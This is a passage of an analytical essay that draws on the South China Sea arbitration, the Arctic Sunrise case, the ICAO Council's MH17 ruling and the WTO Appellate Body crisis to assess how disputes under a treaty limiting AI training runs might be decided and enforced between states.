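| The dispute is really about who owns the islands, which UNCLOS does not cover | The tribunal could decide the claims without deciding who owned any island |
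| The two countries had agreed to negotiate, notably in a 2002 declaration by China and Southeast Asian states | The declaration was a political agreement that did not rule out arbitration |
| The claims are part of drawing a sea boundary, which China excluded in 2006 | Whether a reef gives a state rights to the sea around it is a separate question from where two states' zones meet |

In October 2015 the arbitrators unanimously found that they had jurisdiction over seven of the fifteen claims and postponed their decision on the rest. China called this ruling "null and void".

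The tribunal issued its final award, also unanimous, on 12 July 2016. It found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources inside the nine-dash line. It held that none of the Spratly Islands could give any state an exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a state controls fishing and minerals. China had therefore violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef. The tribunal also found that China had severely damaged coral reefs.

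The tribunal had to test the Philippine evidence without a defendant to challenge it. It questioned the Philippines' lawyers, appointed its own experts on charts, coral and navigation, and searched British and French archives for old surveys. It rejected the Philippine account of two reefs, which suggests that the checks were genuine.

An absent government would cause much more trouble in an AI case. China's construction had destroyed evidence of the reefs' natural state, but the old surveys could replace some of it. If B deleted the logs of a secret training run and refused to admit inspectors, no foreign archive would hold a copy, and the arbitrators might be unable to find that A's claim was well founded. An AI treaty could reduce the problem by giving the tribunal the inspection agency's records and letting it draw conclusions from a refusal to admit inspectors.

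### China since the award

*Philippines commemorates 2016 South China Sea ruling rejected by Beijing* (Gomez, 2026) reports that China has kept its artificial islands and still claims virtually the entire sea. China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, one of the disputed reefs, for a time in late 2016, but only after a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had set the award aside and sought better relations. Their return is therefore poor evidence that China was complying with the award.

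On the tenth anniversary of the South China Sea ruling in July 2026, China's ambassador in Manila called it "thoroughly illegal" (Chen 2026, *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary*), and the embassy called it "a piece of waste paper" (Oliquino 2026, *13 Phl allies reject China’s sea claims*).

Later that month the Philippines deposited a chart of Scarborough Shoal with the UN, showing the baselines from which it measures its territorial sea there. The tribunal had not decided who owns the shoal. China Daily's *Philippines' baseline claims riddled with legal holes* (2026) argues that treaties from 1898 to 1930 put the shoal outside Philippine territory. China's foreign ministry declared the baselines void and accused the Philippines of violating UNCLOS, according to Global Times' *China firmly rejects Philippines' delimitation of so-called 'baselines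 of the territorial sea'* (2026), even though China rejects the award made under that convention.

### The Netherlands against Russia

Russia's boycott of a case brought by the Netherlands ended differently. In September 2013, after Greenpeace activists tried to climb a Russian oil platform in the Arctic, Russian officers boarded their Dutch-registered ship, the *Arctic Sunrise*, seized it and detained the thirty people on board. In October the Netherlands began arbitration under Annex VII of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and Russia refused to take part. The Netherlands named one arbitrator, and the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea named the other four.

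UNCLOS also allows emergency orders before the arbitrators are ready. If the two sides cannot agree within two weeks on another court to issue them, the standing tribunal in Hamburg can do so. On 22 November 2013 it ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone on board in return for a bond of €3.6 million. Russia did not accept the order, but it dropped the prosecutions under a domestic amnesty in December and released the ship in mid-2014. It therefore did much of what the order required without admitting any duty to do so.

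Russia had argued that its declaration excluded disputes about law enforcement. The arbitrators held that they had jurisdiction, because UNCLOS lets states exclude law enforcement disputes only when the disputes concern certain fisheries or marine research matters. In August 2015 they ruled that Russia had broken the convention by boarding and seizing the ship without Dutch consent. In July 2017 they ordered Russia to pay about €5.4 million, plus interest.

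In May 2019 the Dutch and Russian governments announced a settlement under which Russia paid €2.7 million, half of the original sum. A great power that had ignored the whole case therefore still paid part of what it owed. But the amount was trivial for Russia and the activists had gone home years earlier, so paying was far easier than giving up an island or a data centre would be.

### The exception for military activities

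Article 298 of UNCLOS lets a state exclude disputes about military activities, either when it joins or later. A later declaration does not affect a case that has already begun. The state must still obey the convention, but other parties cannot take it to a court or tribunal over these disputes without its consent. It also loses the right to bring such disputes against others, though this matters little to a state that does not want to sue.

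China's 2006 declaration kept one of the most dangerous parts of its dispute with the Philippines out of the arbitration. In 1999 the Philippine navy ran an old landing ship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground on Second Thomas Shoal, and it has kept a few marines on board ever since. In 2014 Chinese government ships tried to stop supplies from reaching them. The tribunal called this a "quintessentially military situation" and said it had no jurisdiction over it, although the blocking ships apparently did not belong to China's navy. The declaration's exception for military activities applied even though China had never mentioned it in the case.

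The stand-off got worse. A photograph in *10 Years On* (Connaroe, 2026) shows Chinese coast guard crews blocking Philippine navy boats at the shoal in June 2024.

The exception did not apply to the artificial islands, however. China had insisted that they were mainly for civilian uses such as search and rescue, and the tribunal accepted this. The arbitrators could therefore rule that the construction was illegal.

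A government accused of breaking an AI treaty would probably learn from the South China Sea case and call its data centre military from the start. Suppose B trains a system ten times over the legal limit. The same model might write software, design drugs and plan air strikes, so B could plausibly describe the run as a defence project. The South China Sea tribunal did not have to decide whether to believe such a claim without evidence, so B could not be sure of winning the point. If it did win, no tribunal could hear the complaint. A treaty like Miotti's with a copy of Article 298 added would still ban military training runs, but there would be no way to judge whether a state had broken the ban.

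The argument for an exception is that some states would refuse to join without one, as Petrig thinks some might have refused to join UNCLOS. One compromise would be to exclude disputes about how armed forces use AI but not disputes about the size of a training run. In a dispute about size, the arbitrators could establish in a closed hearing how many operations B's chips performed, without needing to know what the model was for. Drafters could also require states to claim the exception when they join. Otherwise B could start a secret project and then file a declaration before anyone found out.

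### Whether an ignored award is worth having

The Philippines had no realistic hope of removing China from the reefs by force, so even an award that China ignored could leave the Philippines better off. The award turned a disputed Philippine argument into a finding by five independent arbitrators. In July 2026 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. called it a "definitive benchmark" for interpreting UNCLOS and promised to uphold it, according to *Chinese expert slams Marcos’ speech defending illegal ‘SCS arbitration’ as political grandstanding* (Zhang, 2026). Duterte had put the award aside, but because it did not expire, the next government could take it up again. The award legally binds only China and the Philippines, but Vietnam or Malaysia can cite its reasoning.

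The award has also given the Philippines' partners something specific to support. Oliquino reports that thirteen of them rejected China's claims around the anniversary. Gomez writes that the United States and other allies have used the ruling as a rallying call, and that Washington has repeatedly told China to comply. It is hard to say how much of this support the award produced. The American promise to defend Philippine forces rests on a much older alliance, and many of these governments had their own reasons to oppose China. Robles (2026), in *Against the odds*, reports that officials and analysts credit Philippine deterrence strategies with making China "at least hesitate". If they are right, military preparations may matter more at sea than the award.

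The evidence on reputation is even weaker. China's government probably wouldn't keep denouncing a ruling that did it no harm, but the harm has not been enough to change its behaviour. Russia's payment to the Netherlands is better evidence that an unpaid award can keep causing trouble for the state that owes it. Petrig also cites research suggesting that the mere existence of the UNCLOS procedure affects how states handle maritime disputes. Much of the benefit may therefore come in disputes that never reach a tribunal, though this is little help in working out how to restrain a great power.

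The opposing argument is that other governments learn from each boycott that powerful states can treat compulsory arbitration as optional. UNCLOS has no body to supervise compliance, whereas the winner of a case at the International Court of Justice can at least go to the Security Council. Petrig warns that non-appearance can erode the core of the system while leaving its outward form intact. On this view, a state that openly ignores an award may damage the system more than a dispute that never went to court.

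So far there is little sign of a general collapse. Petrig discusses two boycotts out of 15 arbitrations, one by China and one by Russia, and leaves open whether they are the start of a trend. Russia has since taken part in arbitrations brought by Ukraine, and neither country has left the convention.

An AI ban might survive defiance less well than the law of the sea has. Most countries gain from keeping the rules on shipping and fishing even while China breaks some of them in the South China Sea. But if B ignored an award and kept training a banned system, A might decide that obeying the ban had become too risky. A would have learned from the award that B was cheating but gained no way to make it stop. A list of permitted countermeasures, such as cutting off B's supply of advanced chips, would at least give A an alternative to resuming its own training.

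## A council whose rulings can be appealed: civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 members, including the United States, China and Russia. Its Council, made up of governments, decides disputes under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The losing state can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ).

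### What AI proposals take from ICAO

*International governance of civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or individual systems, that meet international oversight standards. Other countries would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting chips to it. The abstract names ICAO as a model, along with the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The proposal borrows the idea of checking whether each government supervises its own industry properly. The abstract does not mention ICAO's dispute rules or propose a forum where a country could contest a refusal.

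Other proposals borrow much the same features from ICAO. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites it as an example of a body that sets standards and monitors whether countries adopt them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) adds the investigation of incidents, but warns that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. Neither paper lists judging disputes among ICAO's functions in these passages, though a government that loses access to chips or markets because of a bad audit would probably care about that function most.

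### How Articles 84 to 88 work

ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduce the convention's five articles on disputes. Suppose country B closes its airspace to country A's airlines. Under Article 84, A must first try to negotiate. If the talks fail, A can take the case to the Council without B's agreement, because B already consented by joining the convention. B also cannot block the case by refusing to talk. In a 2020 judgment quoted in ICAO's *Final Report of the Working Group* (2024), the ICJ required only that a state make a genuine attempt to negotiate and that the attempt prove futile or end in deadlock.

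Neither A nor B may vote on the case, even if it sits on the Council. ICAO's Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, elects the Council. The Council had 36 members until November 2026, when the Assembly filled four new seats, according to ATC News' *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (2026). Under Article 52, a decision needs a majority of all Council members, now 21 of 40, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

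The loser can appeal to the ICJ, which inherited this role from its predecessor, or to an arbitral tribunal if the other side agrees to one. It must notify the Council of the appeal within sixty days of receiving the decision. Under Article 85, if a state that has not accepted the court's Statute names no arbitrator within three months, the President of the Council picks one from a list. This rule matters little today, because every UN member is automatically a party to the Statute.

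Under Article 86, an appeal normally suspends the Council's decision until the court rules. However, a decision on whether an airline is following the convention stays in force during the appeal unless the Council decides otherwise. Appeals also block rulings at the WTO, where governments can use them to block a ruling indefinitely because the Appellate Body can no longer hear cases. A working court hears appeals from the Council, so the suspension eventually ends.

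The convention sets two penalties. Article 87 requires every member to close its airspace to an airline if the Council finds that the airline is disobeying a final ruling. Article 88 requires the Assembly to suspend the votes of a state "found in default" under the dispute articles. Leloudas, in a presentation published by ICAO, takes this to cover any breach of the convention once the state has used up its appeals. The phrase could also cover only a failure to obey the ruling.

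Losing access to airspace is a much harsher penalty than losing votes, but it applies to airlines, so a government whose soldiers shot down an airliner would lose only its votes.

### Two appeals about jurisdiction

The Council did not decide any dispute on its merits until 2025. Before then, governments settled their complaints, dropped them or spent years arguing over whether the Council could hear them. Cuba filed a complaint against the United States in 1996, and the United States filed one against fifteen EU states, according to the documents listed in the International Court of Justice's *Volume II (Annexes 1-19)*.

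In 1971, after hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore, India barred Pakistani aircraft from its airspace. Pakistan complained to the Council. India replied that the convention no longer applied between the two countries, so the Council had no jurisdiction. The Council rejected this objection in July, and India appealed.

The ICJ ruled against India in August 1972. It held that a state cannot escape a treaty's dispute procedure merely by declaring the treaty terminated or suspended, because any state could then disable the procedure. The two countries later dropped the case. A state accused of violating an AI treaty could easily try India's argument, by claiming that its rival had cheated first and that the treaty no longer bound either of them.

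The second dispute began in June 2017, when Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft as part of a wider blockade. Qatar took the dispute to the Council that October. The four governments argued that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which an aviation council had no power to judge. In June 2018 the Council rejected their objection by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, according to an academic text reproduced in Law Insider's *The proceedings Sample Clauses*. Three of the blockading states had seats on the Council but could not vote, which left 33 of its 36 members eligible.

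The four governments appealed within days. On 14 July 2020 the ICJ dismissed the appeal and held, by fifteen votes to one, that the Council had jurisdiction. It reasoned that the Council could hear a disagreement about aviation even if it had grown out of a larger dispute. By then Qatar had waited more than 32 months to learn that the Council could hear its complaint. The blockade ended in January 2021, before the Council reached the merits.

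ICAO has tried to shorten this stage. The Council's dispute rules, which date from 1957, do not specify how many written arguments the two sides may exchange about an objection. A working group with experts from 23 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, proposed allowing only one reply to an objection unless the Council decides otherwise. That would save some time before the Council rules, but it would not prevent a delay like the two years the Qatar appeal took. An AI treaty could avoid such a delay by allowing only one appeal, after its council has decided the whole case.

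Foysal, in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, counts five ICJ proceedings related to Council decisions, of which the court had decided three. Iran and the United States discontinued another, about an Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988, when they settled it in 1996. Iran began a further appeal in April 2025, after Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom had complained to the Council about an airliner shot down near Tehran in 2020. According to its application (International Court of Justice, 2025), Iran was contesting a ruling on a preliminary objection, as India and the four Arab states had.

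### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands began a case against Russia at the Council in March 2022, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). They relied on Article 3 *bis* of the convention, which forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

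The Council upheld its own jurisdiction, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*. Russia withdrew from the case in 2024, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17*, and the Council continued without it.

On 12 May 2025 "a clear majority" of Council members found that Russia had broken Article 3 *bis*, according to the UK Government's *MH17*, which means at least 19 votes on the 36-seat Council. The Council adopted its written reasons on 30 June. Pezzano's (2026) *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* describes the ruling as the Council's first decision on the merits of any dispute. Australia and the Netherlands had asked for a modest remedy. They wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them over reparation and to help the talks along itself, according to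 the Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*.

Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. It disputes the Council's jurisdiction, standard of proof, procedure and remedies, and denies responsibility for the missile, according to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025). Its main legal argument is that Article 89, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in wartime, removes armed conflict from the convention altogether.

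The Council read Article 89 more narrowly. It accepted that lawful self-defence and military operations that follow the laws of war do not violate Article 3 *bis*, but this did not excuse the destruction of MH17. Pezzano would go further and deny the wartime exception to any state that started the war by aggression. Pezzano concedes that this rule would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

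Article 89 gives the same freedom to a state that declares a national emergency and notifies the Council. A clause like this would be a very large loophole in an AI treaty, because a government that feared losing an AI race could declare an emergency, send the notice and start training.

The appeal is still at the written stage. The court set deadlines of 29 June 2026 for Russia's written case and 29 January 2027 for the reply. On 5 November 2026, Russia's foreign ministry said that the case had moved to the merits and that the Council's decision was frozen, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Article 86 does freeze the decision during the appeal, so more than twelve years after the crash, Australia and the Netherlands have a published finding against Russia that does not yet bind it.

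Even a final ruling might have little effect on Russia. It lost its Council seat in 2022 and failed to regain it in 2025, with 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*. It did not stand in November 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026). Under Article 88, Russia could therefore lose only its vote in the Assembly. The Assembly would have to impose that penalty, and 87 of its members had supported Russia's candidacy months after the Council's finding.

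### Diplomats as judges

Russia's foreign ministry calls the Council politically biased and subject to Western control. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection is older than this case. The Council's members are governments, and their representatives vote on instructions from home. In a separate opinion published by the International Court of Justice (2020), one judge in the Qatar case agreed that the appeal had to fail but denied that the Council was a judicial organ, citing its composition, its way of working and its own rules.

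The Council's conduct in the MH17 case supports this view to some extent. Its member governments voted for the result in May, seven weeks before they adopted the reasons for it. The Council also does political work that a court would avoid. On 31 March 2026 it condemned Iran for violating the airspace of seven Arab states, according to ATC News' *ICAO Council condemns Iran for unlawful airspace violations affecting civil aviation safety* (2026). Less than a year earlier, Iran had appealed to the ICJ in a case that the same Council was judging.

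Barring the parties from voting removes only the most obvious conflict of interest, because the accused state's allies and rivals still vote. But it does prevent the deadlock possible under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's November draft, in which either the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that independent judges have the last word. The ICJ made a similar point in 1972, when it described the appeal as a way to check that the Council stays within its powers. The court has agreed with the Council in every appeal it has decided so far, which suggests that diplomats with legal advice can judge jurisdiction correctly.

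Those appeals did not test the Council's findings of fact, however. Australia and the Netherlands now stress that the court's review is limited and that the Council has already examined a large body of evidence. Russia wants the court to consider the complex facts of the crash. If the court defers to the Council on the evidence, an appeal will correct legal errors but not a biased reading of the facts. Disputes over AI training would be mostly about facts, so an AI treaty with this structure should let the court examine the evidence afresh or give the fact-finding to an independent body.

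Russia's behaviour is probably the best evidence for allowing appeals. It walked out of the Council's proceedings but then appealed to the ICJ, its first case there as an applicant. It may only have wanted to suspend the ruling, and it insists that appealing does not mean recognizing the Council's decision. But it has had to put its arguments to judges, which it did not do in the *Arctic Sunrise* arbitration.

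### A state under an AI agency's order

Suppose an AI agency orders state B to switch off a cluster of 100,000 chips because its inspectors suspect a banned training run. B insists the chips are only serving customers. If the treaty copied the Chicago Convention, B might be unable to bring a case, because Article 84 covers only disagreements between states. Russia could appeal because Australia and the Netherlands had brought the complaint, and it named them, not ICAO, as its opponents. If the agency acted on its own inspectors' report, B would have no state to name as its opponent. A country that lost its certificate under the proposal by Trager and colleagues could face the same problem.

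Drafters could solve this by letting B contest the order before the council and requiring a state that supports the order to defend it, so that any appeal would have a state on each side. The treaty should also make the court's judgment binding on the agency, since a judgment between two states does not automatically bind an organization that took no part in the case.

B would also need to know whether to keep the chips switched off during the appeal. In the MH17 case, the deadline for the other side's written answer is more than 16 months after Russia's application, and the hearings come after that.

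| During the appeal | If B is training a banned system | If B is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| The appeal suspends the whole order | B can finish the run before the court rules | B loses nothing |
| The whole order stays in force | The run stops, and B may have to give up its chips | B may lose its chips before the court clears it |
| The shutdown stays in force, but B keeps the chips | The run stops | The chips stand idle until the ruling |

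Leaving the shutdown in force while B keeps its chips seems the best of these options. This resembles the distinction in Article 86, under which decisions about airlines stay in force during an appeal and most others are suspended. It could still be very expensive for an innocent state. At 2025 prices, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips cost about $3 billion, and they would lose much of their value during a two-year appeal. Articles 84 to 88 provide no compensation for a state that wins its appeal, so an AI treaty would have to add it, preferably with a deadline for the court's ruling.

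This kind of appeal would greatly help a smaller country facing an agency that its rivals control. B would get a reasoned public judgment from judges who do not take instructions from those rivals, and no single government could prevent it by keeping the court's seats empty. An appeal would help little against a great power that refused to switch off its chips, and the treaty would then depend on penalties. An AI version of Article 87 could require every party to stop buying AI services from a company that disobeys a final ruling, much like the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose. That could seriously hurt a company with foreign customers, but not a military laboratory, which has none.

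## Where one powerful state can stop each procedure

Under every procedure described so far, a great power can refuse to comply in the end. The procedures differ in how many earlier chances it has to stop the case. In the table, B is a great power that has joined the treaty and is accused of breaking it.

| Procedure | Consent | Appointment | Adoption | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation (Miotti's draft) | B can refuse anything beyond talks | No judges to appoint | No ruling to adopt | B owes only what it agrees to in a settlement |
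| Political council by majority (MIRI's September treaty) | B cannot refuse the case | B can reject every inspector | B needs seven of the other 14 members to vote no or abstain | B can refuse |
| Council by consensus (MIRI's November agreement) | B cannot refuse the case | B can reject every inspector | B can veto the finding if it sits on the Council | B can refuse |
| WTO panel and appeal | B cannot refuse the case | B can keep the Appellate Body empty, but not the panel | B has no veto, but an appeal to the empty Appellate Body has the same effect | B can refuse and face retaliation |
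| International Court of Justice | B can refuse unless it has already accepted jurisdiction | B cannot keep seats empty | No vote | B can refuse, and can veto enforcement if it is a permanent member of the Security Council |
| Arbitration with default appointment (law of the sea) | B can use an exception, such as the one for military activities | An outside official fills the seats | No vote | B can refuse |
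| Council with appeal (civil aviation) | B cannot refuse the case, but its objections can take years | B cannot keep seats empty | B cannot vote and needs allies to defeat the finding; an appeal suspends it | B can refuse |

B has the fewest chances to stop the procedure when it has accepted the jurisdiction of a court or arbitrators without exceptions, because it can then only ignore their decision. But the decision is of little use to the accuser if it comes too late.

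### A hidden training run

Suppose the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and state B secretly starts one of 10²⁵ on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At half that speed, the run passes the limit after a little over two days and finishes after 23. The chips would have cost about $300 million in 2025, which a great power can easily afford. The run is not unusually large. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. To give each procedure its best chance, assume that state A finds out on the first day and complains at once.

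Under Miotti's draft, A can demand consultations, but B can take as long as it likes to answer. Adding the WTO's deadlines would hardly help, because B could reply on the tenth day and start consultations on the thirtieth, a week after the run ended, and still meet both deadlines. If A then proposed arbitration, B would decline.

MIRI's September treaty is much faster. B must answer within five days. If the Council approved an inspection on the sixth day, B would have to open the building on the seventh, with the run about 30 per cent complete. B's best move is to reject every proposed inspector, since nobody else can choose the team. A could still ask the Council to rule without an inspection, and with all 15 members present, eight votes would be enough to order B to stop. That might happen in the second week, but the Council has no deadline, and some members would want better evidence before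 voting against a great power.

The November agreement gives B the same five days to answer. If B is the United States or China, it then vetoes the inspection and the finding. The procedure could end on the sixth day, with 17 days of training left, and A would have to give up or consider Protective Actions.

A case on the WTO model begins with 60 days of consultations. B can block the first request for a panel, which delays A by about another month, and a panel as fast as the one on American tax credits takes 16 months more. A gets its report after about 19 months, by which time B could have completed 25 such runs one after another. B then appeals to the empty tribunal. The blockade causes only part of the delay. Howse writes that a dispute could take up to three years even with a working Appellate Body, so litigation would have been pointless against the limits on trade in medical goods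 during the pandemic.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear A's case only if B has accepted its jurisdiction. If B has, A can ask for an emergency order to pause the run. In the six examples from Nicaragua to Gaza, the court took between one and 73 days to issue such an order, and three of the orders came within 23 days. A might therefore get its order in time, but B could ignore it. The final judgment would come much later. In Nicaragua's case, it took more than two years.

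In an arbitration, if B refuses to name an arbitrator, the outside official appoints one for it. Under the law of the sea timetable, A would have a full tribunal after about 104 days, but the award could take much longer. The Philippines waited almost three and a half years for its award. A standing court can issue an emergency order in the meantime, but the Netherlands waited about seven weeks for one after it began its case against Russia. If B had filed a military exception before the run started, A might not get even an emergency order.

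The aviation council took more than three years to rule on flight MH17, and Russia's appeal will keep the ruling suspended into 2027 at least. B could also object to the council's jurisdiction and appeal the decision on that objection before the council rules on the merits. Qatar waited 32 months for a decision on such an objection.

Only a council that works in days, or a court issuing an emergency order, has much chance of acting before this training run ends. With 100,000 chips, B would finish in a little over two days, before either could act. A later ruling could still require B to delete the model or stop using it, but B could keep a copy, and an inspector would struggle to prove it. Rivals in AI may be only about six months apart, so A could hardly wait 19 months for a panel before deciding whether to resume its own training.

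### Whether the WTO's experience applies to AI

No AI governance author appears to have drawn a lesson from the collapse of the Appellate Body. Those who mention the WTO tend to admire it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes the WTO as so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. The paper came out within weeks of the day the Appellate Body stopped functioning. Its warning that a central institution "might break before it bends" fits the Appellate Body very well, but its examples come from the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization.

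Almost six years after the Appellate Body collapsed, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, still recommended the WTO's "binding arbitration" as a model for settling AI disputes. That term now fits the MPIA, the substitute some members set up, better than it fits the WTO itself.

Other AI proposals leave the matter for later. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests that a protocol could create "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes", along with a council and an agency. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which looks for lessons in international security agreements, lists responses to confirmed violations as a subject for future work. A post on Völkerrechtsblog warns the World AI Cooperation Organization about deadlock, but uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as its example rather than the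 WTO. Investment lawyers have been quicker to use the WTO case. *Precedent Without Rules?* applies it to an appeal system that a UN commission is considering for disputes between investors and states.

The WTO case applies to an AI treaty only if a single state disabled a check on its own conduct, a rule made this possible, and the treaty would have the same weakness.

The United States disabled the Appellate Body by itself, by blocking appointments to it. No other member has joined in, and 132 now ask for appointments to resume. But the other members helped weaken the rest of the dispute settlement system. They chose not to force a vote on appointments, and at least eleven of them have escaped rulings against them by appealing to the Appellate Body when it had no one to hear the appeal.

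It is harder to say whether the rule or American power was the cause, because the blockade needed both a rule that let one member object and a member that the others did not dare override. Any member could have used the rule in the same way. *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body* (Van den Bossche, 2021) records one earlier attempt, in 2008, when Taiwan objected to the appointment of Yuejiao Zhang of China, but Taiwan did not hold out and Zhang took the seat. The United States has been able to hold out since 2017, largely because other governments are afraid of losing it. Yet its power would not have been enough without the rule. The United States was just as angry with the ICJ in 1986 and could not remove a single judge.

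A better rule would therefore have protected the appointments, but not the tribunal's budget or staff. According to Van den Bossche, the United States also opposed hiring more staff for the Appellate Body because it believed a short-staffed tribunal would be less able to overreach. In March 2019 Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, told a Senate committee that the crisis was "leverage" for wider reform of the WTO. A government with that aim would probably have looked for another way to apply pressure if it had been unable to block appointments.

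The claim that an AI treaty would have the same weakness is the most doubtful of the three. None of the published drafts has a standing tribunal that one state could empty by blocking appointments. Miotti's draft lets B stop a case by refusing consent, and MIRI's November agreement lets a Council member stop it by blocking adoption. MIRI's September treaty comes closest to the WTO's problem, because it does not settle what majority the Conference needs to elect Council members. The Appellate Body's collapse is therefore better evidence of how a determined government behaves than of how an AI treaty would fail. After the WTO's founders removed the veto over rulings, the United States used its remaining veto over the appointment of judges.

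### Objections to the comparison

The negotiators of 1994 misjudged how the Appellate Body would work. Governments expected so few appeals that they gave its members part-time contracts and spoke of "sporadic trips to Geneva". If they also overlooked the danger that one member could block appointments, the case may not tell us much about treaties written with more care. But *Loophole or Fire Alarm?* (2021) considers another reading, in which the power to block appointments is an alarm that members may pull when they dislike where the organization is going. The article argues that filling the seven seats will not be enough, because governments may use the power again as a regular bargaining tactic unless members also declare it a loophole. Drafters of AI treaties should worry about either reading, because after a treaty takes effect, a state that benefits from a bad rule can often prevent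 its repair.

Another objection is that the blockade was itself a check on judges who had exceeded their mandate. *Chronicle of a crisis foretold*, by Miranda and Sánchez Miranda, blames the Appellate Body's predicament on its own flawed decisions. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the Appellate Body, accepts that it was wrong whenever it reviewed a panel's ordinary findings about national law. Van den Bossche also accepts that systematic overreach would have justified the blockade, but does not think the United States has proved that the overreach was systematic.

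An AI tribunal would need some check on its interpretations. It might rule, for example, that serving a model to customers counts as training if the developer later learns from their conversations, and governments could reasonably want to reverse that. Blocking appointments until the tribunal has no members would leave the ruling in place and stop every other case. A vote of the parties could set aside that interpretation without affecting other cases. WTO members have this power, with a three-quarters majority, but have never used it, so an AI treaty would probably need a lower threshold.

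Much of the WTO system went on working after the Appellate Body collapsed, but this is less reassuring for AI than for trade. A tariff can last for years, so a panel's finding may still help when it arrives late, and removing the tariff ends most of the harm. Removing a trained model is much harder. The comparison with trade is fairer for routine complaints, such as one about a late register of chips. Howse notes that WTO members have had some success in resolving technical disputes about product regulations through committee talks rather than litigation. An AI agency could handle most of its business in the same way.

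Trade retaliation has no clear counterpart in AI. A WTO member that wins a dispute can raise tariffs against the loser, but a state cannot sensibly respond to another state's banned training run by conducting one itself. It could withhold chips, cloud services or access to its market, provided the violator needs one of them.

This difference also means that B would gain less by blocking a ruling. At the WTO, a blocked ruling protects the loser from authorized retaliation. Under MIRI's drafts, A may act on its own evidence whether or not the Council has ruled, so B would have no such protection, and a frightened rival might attack it. An innocent government would therefore have more reason than a WTO defendant to let the case go ahead, though a guilty one might still prefer to risk blocking it.

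The hardest objection for a drafter is that a treaty that relies on two powers depends on their consent anyway. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO may simply have been expressions of American power. Gadget Review's *Despite Explosive US Opposition, UN Gives Green Light to AI Panel* reports that when the UN approved a scientific panel on AI, an American representative called it a "significant overreach" and said the country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". A country that objects to a scientific panel seems unlikely to accept a binding ruling on its data centres soon.

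A treaty can't force a government to remain a member, but it can determine whether the government consents to dispute settlement once, when it joins, or again at every step of every case. The United States has kept its seat and its rights at the WTO for the seven years in which nobody could hear an appeal against it. If it had needed to leave the WTO to escape rulings, it would have had to weigh the loss of those rights against its complaints about the judges.

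A member state that obstructs a treaty's procedures can also do harm that outlasts a single dispute. The Hinrich Foundation (2025) argues that WTO members will hesitate to negotiate new rules if they cannot expect to enforce them. An AI treaty would need new rules often, because training methods change quickly.

### What the remedies would fix

Lawyers have proposed some fixes for the WTO, and other treaties already contain several more. For each fix, the table lists the step that it prevents a single state from blocking.

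| Remedy | Closes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by majority | Appointment | Compliance |
| Members stay until replaced | Appointment, while enough of them remain | Appointment, if members die or resign; compliance |
| Default appointment | Appointment | Consent, if the treaty allows exceptions; compliance |
| Automatic adoption | Adoption | Appointment; compliance |
| Barring a party from voting on its own case | Adoption, in a large council | Adoption, if its allies have enough votes; compliance |
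| Loss of benefits for obstruction | None completely, but it makes blocking at any point more costly | Adoption, if governments must vote on the penalty; compliance, if B can do without the benefits |

Trade lawyers have argued most about appointing Appellate Body members by majority vote. In *Beyond the MPIA*, Gao prefers this to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, acknowledges that many members reject it as the "nuclear option". Vidigal called such appointments "legally fragile and politically unwarranted" in *Living Without the Appellate Body* (2019). In *Appointing Appellate Body Members by Majority* (2021), he drafted an interpretation for members to adopt before voting.

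A new treaty can avoid the legal quarrel by providing for a vote from the start, but B may still refuse to join if its rivals can choose all the judges. As a compromise, the treaty could adapt the ICJ's system of two separate majorities, requiring a majority of all parties and a majority of the states with large chip clusters. The second group would need at least three members, because a majority of two is both of them, which would give each a veto.

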